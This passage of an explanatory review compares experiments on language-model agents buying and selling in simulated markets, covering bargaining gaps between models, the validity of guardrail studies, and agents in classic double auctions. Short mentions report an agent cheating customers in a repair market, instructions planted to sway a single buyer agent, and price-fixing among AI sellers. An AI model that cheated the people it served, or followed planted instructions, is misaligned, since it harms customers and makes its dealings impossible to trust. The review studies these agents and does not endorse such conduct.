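| Selling price, 44 items sold once by each model | +$3.64 | 0.011 | $0.90 to $6.40 |
| Selling price, all 782 deals in the four markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
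| Price paid by the buyer, all 782 deals | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The intervals are rough calculations from the estimates and p-values that Anthropic reports. The effects are probably real, but the true effect on either side of a sale could be anywhere from very little to about $5. The average item sold for $20.05, so by the central estimates, a person with the weaker agent lost 12 or 13 per cent of the average price.

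In the real market, participants bought and sold between two and three items each on average. At that rate, a participant whose agent ran on Haiku would have lost about $14 over the week from worse prices alone.

Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap overstates the effect of the buyer's model, because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The $2.45 estimate comes from comparing sales of the same item. Even that may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities as well as at bargaining.

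A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus opened at $60 for the ruby and attracted several bidders, while Haiku opened at $40 and came down, so part of the difference may be due to the agent's opening price.

Because a better price for one employee is a worse price for another, the price advantages would largely cancel out if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, although each person alone would still have a reason to switch. More deals could benefit both sides, but Opus users' two extra deals may have come partly at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same goods. Project Deal therefore gives better evidence on who gains from a stronger agent than on whether stronger agents benefit the market as a whole.

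Menu prices in Magentic Marketplace were fixed, so a weak buyer agent hurt its user by choosing badly. In these second-hand markets, a buyer agent could choose the right bicycle and still cost its user money by bargaining badly.

### Whether people noticed

The survey asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.345). Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku.

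Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage, which the evidence fits but can't establish. Only 28 people were compared, and 17 of them preferred Opus. A significant result would have required at least 20, and 17 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42 to 76 per cent. The fairness scale, which ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other with 4 in the middle, may also hide a difference. If its ends stood for the buyer and the seller, the ratings of a Haiku user who overpaid for one item and sold another too cheaply would average out at fair.

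Still, it would be surprising if people had noticed. A person who pays $14 for a lamp cannot know that another agent would have got it for $12, and most people probably care more about the lamp than the $2 difference. In an ordinary market, they would not even see the results of three parallel markets. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. A company could learn more by having two models negotiate for the same item, as Anthropic did.

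The 12 per cent loss may not carry over to buying a used car or dealing with a dishonest seller. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues. Half the items sold for $12 or less, and Anthropic gave the participants the money they spent. It did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and no seller was instructed to deceive anyone.

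### Instructions, patience and taste

Participants could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for that, Anthropic found that the tactics had no significant effect on sale prices. Buyers who asked for the same tactics paid 56 cents more on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

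Other instructions can matter a great deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts that lost value with delay. Of the factors they varied, the level of patience they told an agent to have most influenced how the two sides split the gains. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation their analysis could explain. An agent that believes it can wait may actually hold out for a better offer, whereas a request for toughness changes its tone.

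Liang and Xu also found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor than its capability rank of which side would gain. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it could not have detected this. A buyer who chooses an agent by its general test scores might therefore get a poor bargainer.

Better bargaining is also of little use if the agent buys the wrong thing. One participant in Project Deal received the same model of snowboard that he already owned. Anthropic's later experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), looked at this problem more closely by having agents swap books that employees at six offices wanted to give away. It compared each agent's ranking of ten books with its user's. After a five-minute chat, agent and user agreed on which of two books was better in 61 per cent of pairs. Guessing would have achieved 50 per cent, but Anthropic calls the result surprisingly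 good for such a short conversation.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users. A buyer agent in Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, started with a complete list of requirements, so it never had to find out what its customer wanted.

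## What these simulations measure: a validity audit and a comparison with human traders

A simulated market produces figures for prices, profits and welfare even if its agents don't behave like the buyers and sellers they represent. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) checked their own simulated hotel market for this problem and then rejected their main result.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In the hotel market, for example, the researchers told a language model that it was a self-interested seller. If the model doesn't actually pursue profit, its earnings don't show what a profit-seeking hotel would earn, however precise the figures are.

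### A hotel market with two protective rules

In each conversation, a seller agent asks a buyer agent two rounds of questions and then offers a room, with extras such as breakfast, a view or late checkout. The researchers set what each extra is worth to the guest, what it costs the hotel, and how good the guest's alternative is. They can therefore calculate what both sides gain:

guest's gain = value of the stay − price − value of the alternative

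hotel's gain = price − cost

Total welfare is the sum of the two. The price cancels out, because whatever the guest pays, the hotel receives.

Zhu and Chang tested whether two platform rules, which they call guardrails, could improve this market. One stops seller agents from asking about a guest's budget, urgency or alternatives. The other allows only essentials in the basic offer, so that guests can decline every extra. They compared markets with both rules to markets with neither, using three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and the same 30 invented guests.

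The rules seemed to raise welfare with all three models, but Zhu and Chang had also changed the scaffold (the code and prompts around the model). Without the rules, the seller offered the guest a single take-it-or-leave-it package, while with them, the seller priced the extras separately and ordinary software picked the best combination for the guest. They then reran the experiment with separate prices and the same software in every market.

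| Model size (parameters) | Original welfare gain per guest | Gain with the same scaffold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The gain nearly vanished with the smallest model and became a loss with the mid-sized one. The original gain may still have been real, but it probably came from the itemised offers and the software that chose among them. A platform could adopt those too, though the experiment was not designed to test them.

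### Running the conversations again

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and Zhu and Chang had run each conversation only once. They took the four guests who had gained most with the largest model and ran their conversations three more times, with and without the rules. These guests' average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3, and one of them now lost 68.3.

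Some of that fall was inevitable, because the researchers had picked the four most extreme results, and extreme results tend to be partly luck. But those four guests had accounted for the whole gain with the largest model. Their gains totaled 916, while all 30 guests together gained only about 714, so the other 26 lost about 8 each on average. Most of the overall gain came from a rise in bookings from 23 guests to 27, which could happen if a few conversations ended differently by chance.

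Zhu and Chang also checked whether the seller agent responded to incentives. They gave the largest model three versions of its instructions and ran six conversations with each.

| Seller's instructions | Average profit | Questions about what the guest would pay, per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Be compliant | 25.8 | 0.17 |
| Be self-interested | 57.5 | 0.17 |
| Strong pressure to make a profit | 33.8 | 0.83 |

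The seller under strong pressure pried more but earned less than the ordinary self-interested seller. Six conversations are too few to establish this order, so Zhu and Chang call the check inconclusive. A low profit could also mean either that the seller isn't trying or that it is trying badly, since pushy human sellers can lose customers too. Larger models may respond differently. In Erlei and Meub's repair market, whether GPT-5.1 cheated depended largely on its instructions.

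### A transfer and a real loss

Even a reliable gain for guests would not show that the rules benefited the market as a whole. Suppose a room costs the hotel $80 and is worth $200 to a guest with no alternative. Breakfast costs the hotel $30 but is worth only $10 to this guest.

| Sale | Guest's gain | Hotel's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room at $190 | $10 | $110 | $120 |
| Room at $150 | $50 | $70 | $120 |
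| Room with compulsory breakfast at $200 | $10 | $90 | $100 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A rule that lowers the price from $190 to $150 transfers $40 from the hotel to the guest without creating any value. The compulsory breakfast destroys $20 of value, but anyone who counted only the guest's gain would miss this loss because the guest does no worse than in the first row.

A hotel that knew exactly what this guest would pay would have no reason to force the breakfast on anyone, because it could earn $120 by charging $200 for the room alone, but only $100 by charging $210 with breakfast. The hotel would take the guest's entire gain, but nothing would be wasted.

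Zhu and Chang tested this with two simple programs in place of the seller agent. One always made the most profitable offer, while the other forced guests to take up to two extras that cost more than they were worth. The changes that the researchers report for 60 guests imply these averages:

| Scripted seller | Guests' gain | Hotels' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable offer, no rules | 0 | 169.1 | 169.1 |
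| Wasteful extras, no rules | 0 | 125.9 | 125.9 |
| Either seller, both rules | 44.0 | 100.6 | 144.6 |

The rules gave guests the same 44.0 in both cases. They raised total welfare by 18.7 with the wasteful seller but lowered it by 24.5 with the profit-maximising seller, probably because a seller that knows less about its guests sets some prices too high and loses sales. A platform might still want the rules to benefit guests. But whether they raise total welfare depends on how sellers behave without them, which the experiments with language models could not establish.

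### The same checks applied to Magentic Marketplace

Zhu and Chang draw four checks from their experience that a simulation should pass before anyone draws policy conclusions from it. They did not audit Magentic Marketplace, but its published design allows a rough assessment.

| Check | Hotel market | Magentic Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Agents respond to the goals they are given | Inconclusive | Not tested |
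| Only the thing under test changes | Failed, then passed | Mostly passes when models are compared |
| Results hold up when repeated | Inconclusive | Five runs, always with the same customers |
| The accounts cover both sides | Passed | Customers only |

Bansal and colleagues attribute lost welfare to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. They could have tested this by telling buyer agents more firmly to compare offers and checking whether they did. Such instructions might not help much, because in the large shop that Li and colleagues built, written advice to keep looking was far less effective than a compulsory check before payment.

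Magentic Marketplace ran every model in the same simple loop with the same five actions, so comparisons between models are reasonably fair. But it used only one agent design, so its results can't separate a model's limits from those of the loop.

The five runs of each experiment used the same customers, so they can't show whether the results depend on this particular group. This matters most for the first-proposal rates, which are probably based on 15 purchases each. The researchers could easily check by repeating the experiments with new customers, which their software can generate.

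The omission of sellers' gains matters most for interpreting the dollar figures. Magentic Marketplace has menu prices but no costs, so nobody can calculate the restaurants' profits. Suppose the $18 order from the earlier examples costs a restaurant $8 to provide and is worth $40 to the customer. The customer then gains $22 and the restaurant gains $10, but the restaurant's gain can't be calculated without the $8 cost.

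| What goes wrong | Customer's loss | Loss to both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $2 too much | $2 | $0 |
| The order lacks the required patio | $40 | $40 |
| The agent buys nothing | $22 | $32 |

Consumer welfare therefore overstates the loss to society from overpaying and understates the loss from missing orders. If all the offers are suitable, first-proposal bias mostly moves money from customers to sellers. Long lists of search results did more serious harm when they led to unsuitable or missing orders, which caused most of Claude Sonnet 4's losses.

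Microsoft's researchers acknowledge some of these limits. Bansal calls the results early findings in his talk, and he and his colleagues say in their blog post that the outcomes depended on the marketplace's design as well as on the agents' abilities. They plan to study markets that change over time and agents that work under human supervision.

### Testing whole markets

Bansal and colleagues argue that researchers need to simulate a market from search to payment, because parts that work well alone can fail together. In his talk, Bansal goes further and says that the behaviours they found emerge only when researchers test societies of agents at scale.

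That claim is too strong for most of their findings. The test of search position used only three businesses, and *PriceBench* found similar biases in models that simply chose between two hotels. A planted instruction can work on a single agent. The argument fits the findings on long search results better, because poor matches, badly chosen contacts and hasty acceptance may have combined there. It also fits BazaarBench, where sellers could promise an item twice only because several buyers wanted it.

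*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides better evidence that a market's rules affect how capable its agents appear. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 120, from three trades. Chupilkin kept these numbers fixed and changed only the rules of trade, running ten markets of five rounds for each combination of model and rules. The table gives the share of the possible gain that each market achieved.

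| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits a sealed price and software matches them | 92% | 98% | 64% | 100% | 89% |
| Double auction: traders act one at a time | 80% | 89% | 81% | 35% | 72% |
| Sellers post prices | 68% | 75% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Buyers post prices | 68% | 86% | 51% | 60% | 66% |
| Random pairs bargain | 54% | 57% | 33% | 81% | 56% |

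Gemini was the best trader in the call market and by far the worst in the double auction. A ranking of models from Magentic Marketplace might change just as much under different rules.

Some of the differences come from the rules alone. When buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, some of the best-matched pairs never meet, so even perfect bargainers would average only about 84 per cent. Gemini's 81 per cent was close to that limit.

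The results also bear on the proposal to hold all offers until every seller has answered. A call market, which collects prices in a similar way, did better than the double auction with three of the four models but worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so collecting offers may not help every agent. Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs.

### Language models in a classroom experiment from 1962

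In a double auction, buyers announce what they would pay, sellers announce what they would accept, and anyone can take an offer from the other side. Most large stock exchanges work roughly like this. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, had people trade an imaginary good this way during class. Each person had a card with a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept.

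In Smith's first test, 11 buyers and 11 sellers had limits from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers could trade without loss. Economists call this price the competitive equilibrium, because as many people are willing to buy as to sell. None of the traders knew the others' limits, yet prices settled close to $2.00 within five rounds.

Markets don't seem to need clever traders to produce good results. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with programs that named random prices but could not trade at a loss. Their auctions achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gain. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws the usual lesson that a market's results depend mostly on its structure.

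Results with language models have been poorer. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) found that ChatGPT agents did not reach equilibrium. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's first test with newer models, running ten markets per model. In every round, the software gave randomly chosen traders up to 300 turns to make an offer. A new offer had to improve on the best one from the same side, and a trade happened as soon as a buyer's price met a seller's.

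| Traders (first round → fifth round) | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | $0.49 → $0.56 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | $0.40 → $0.31 | 47% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | $0.55 → $0.23 | 79% → 91% |
| People | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | $0.24 → $0.07 | 67–100% → 100% |

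Smith did not report what share of the possible gain his traders achieved, but he recorded how many people traded who should not have at the equilibrium price. In the last round there were none, and all six suitable buyers and sellers traded, so they achieved the full gain. GPT-5.4 mini came fairly close, although its prices varied about three times as much. It also did better than the two larger models, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of size.

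The larger models left more trades unmade. Most agents improved on an earlier offer by only one cent. At that rate, closing a $1 gap between buyers' and sellers' offers takes 100 turns, a third of the round. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited to accept until the gap had almost disappeared, while Gemini agents accepted when it was about 50 cents. Bansal and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, with buyer agents accepting offers hastily. Those buyers could not make a binding counter-offer, whereas an auction trader can always try for one more cent.

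The comparison with people also has validity problems. Smith told buyers to be willing to pay their full limit "rather than have their wants go unsatisfied", and gave sellers a similar instruction. The language models were told only to maximise profit, not how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade. Smith also called for final offers before closing a round, while the agents knew there was a limit on offers but not what it was. The human figures come from one classroom session. Running Gode and Sunder's random traders for the same 300 turns would show how much of the shortfall came from the time limit.

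These results also complicate the search for price-fixing among AI sellers. Researchers have taken high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion. Struski and colleagues point out that this inference assumes honest agents would reach the competitive price, and their own honest agents did not reliably do so.

### Anchoring on the opening offer

Struski and colleagues report that the opening offer anchored the other side. The opening side's first offers varied widely, but the other side's fell in a much narrower range. With GPT-5.4, almost every trader on the second side opened at its own limit. If a seller began by asking $3.20, for example, a buyer with a limit of $3.00 would bid the full $3.00, although it could have started at $1.50 and raised its bid later. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern partly reversed, and in some runs the opening side gave up its profit instead.

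GPT-5.4's behavior may not be anchoring. An anchored buyer would bid more after seeing a higher price. A buyer that bids its limit whether the seller asks $3.20 or $4.00 is reacting to receiving an offer, not to the price offered. Struski and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by setting the opening price themselves and checking whether the buyer's bids change with it.

An anchored trader goes on to judge or name other prices, whereas a buyer agent that pays for the first proposal in Magentic Marketplace stops before considering any others. Holding proposals until they have all arrived would stop an agent from paying too early, but an agent that reads a $30 quote first might still find $25 cheap.
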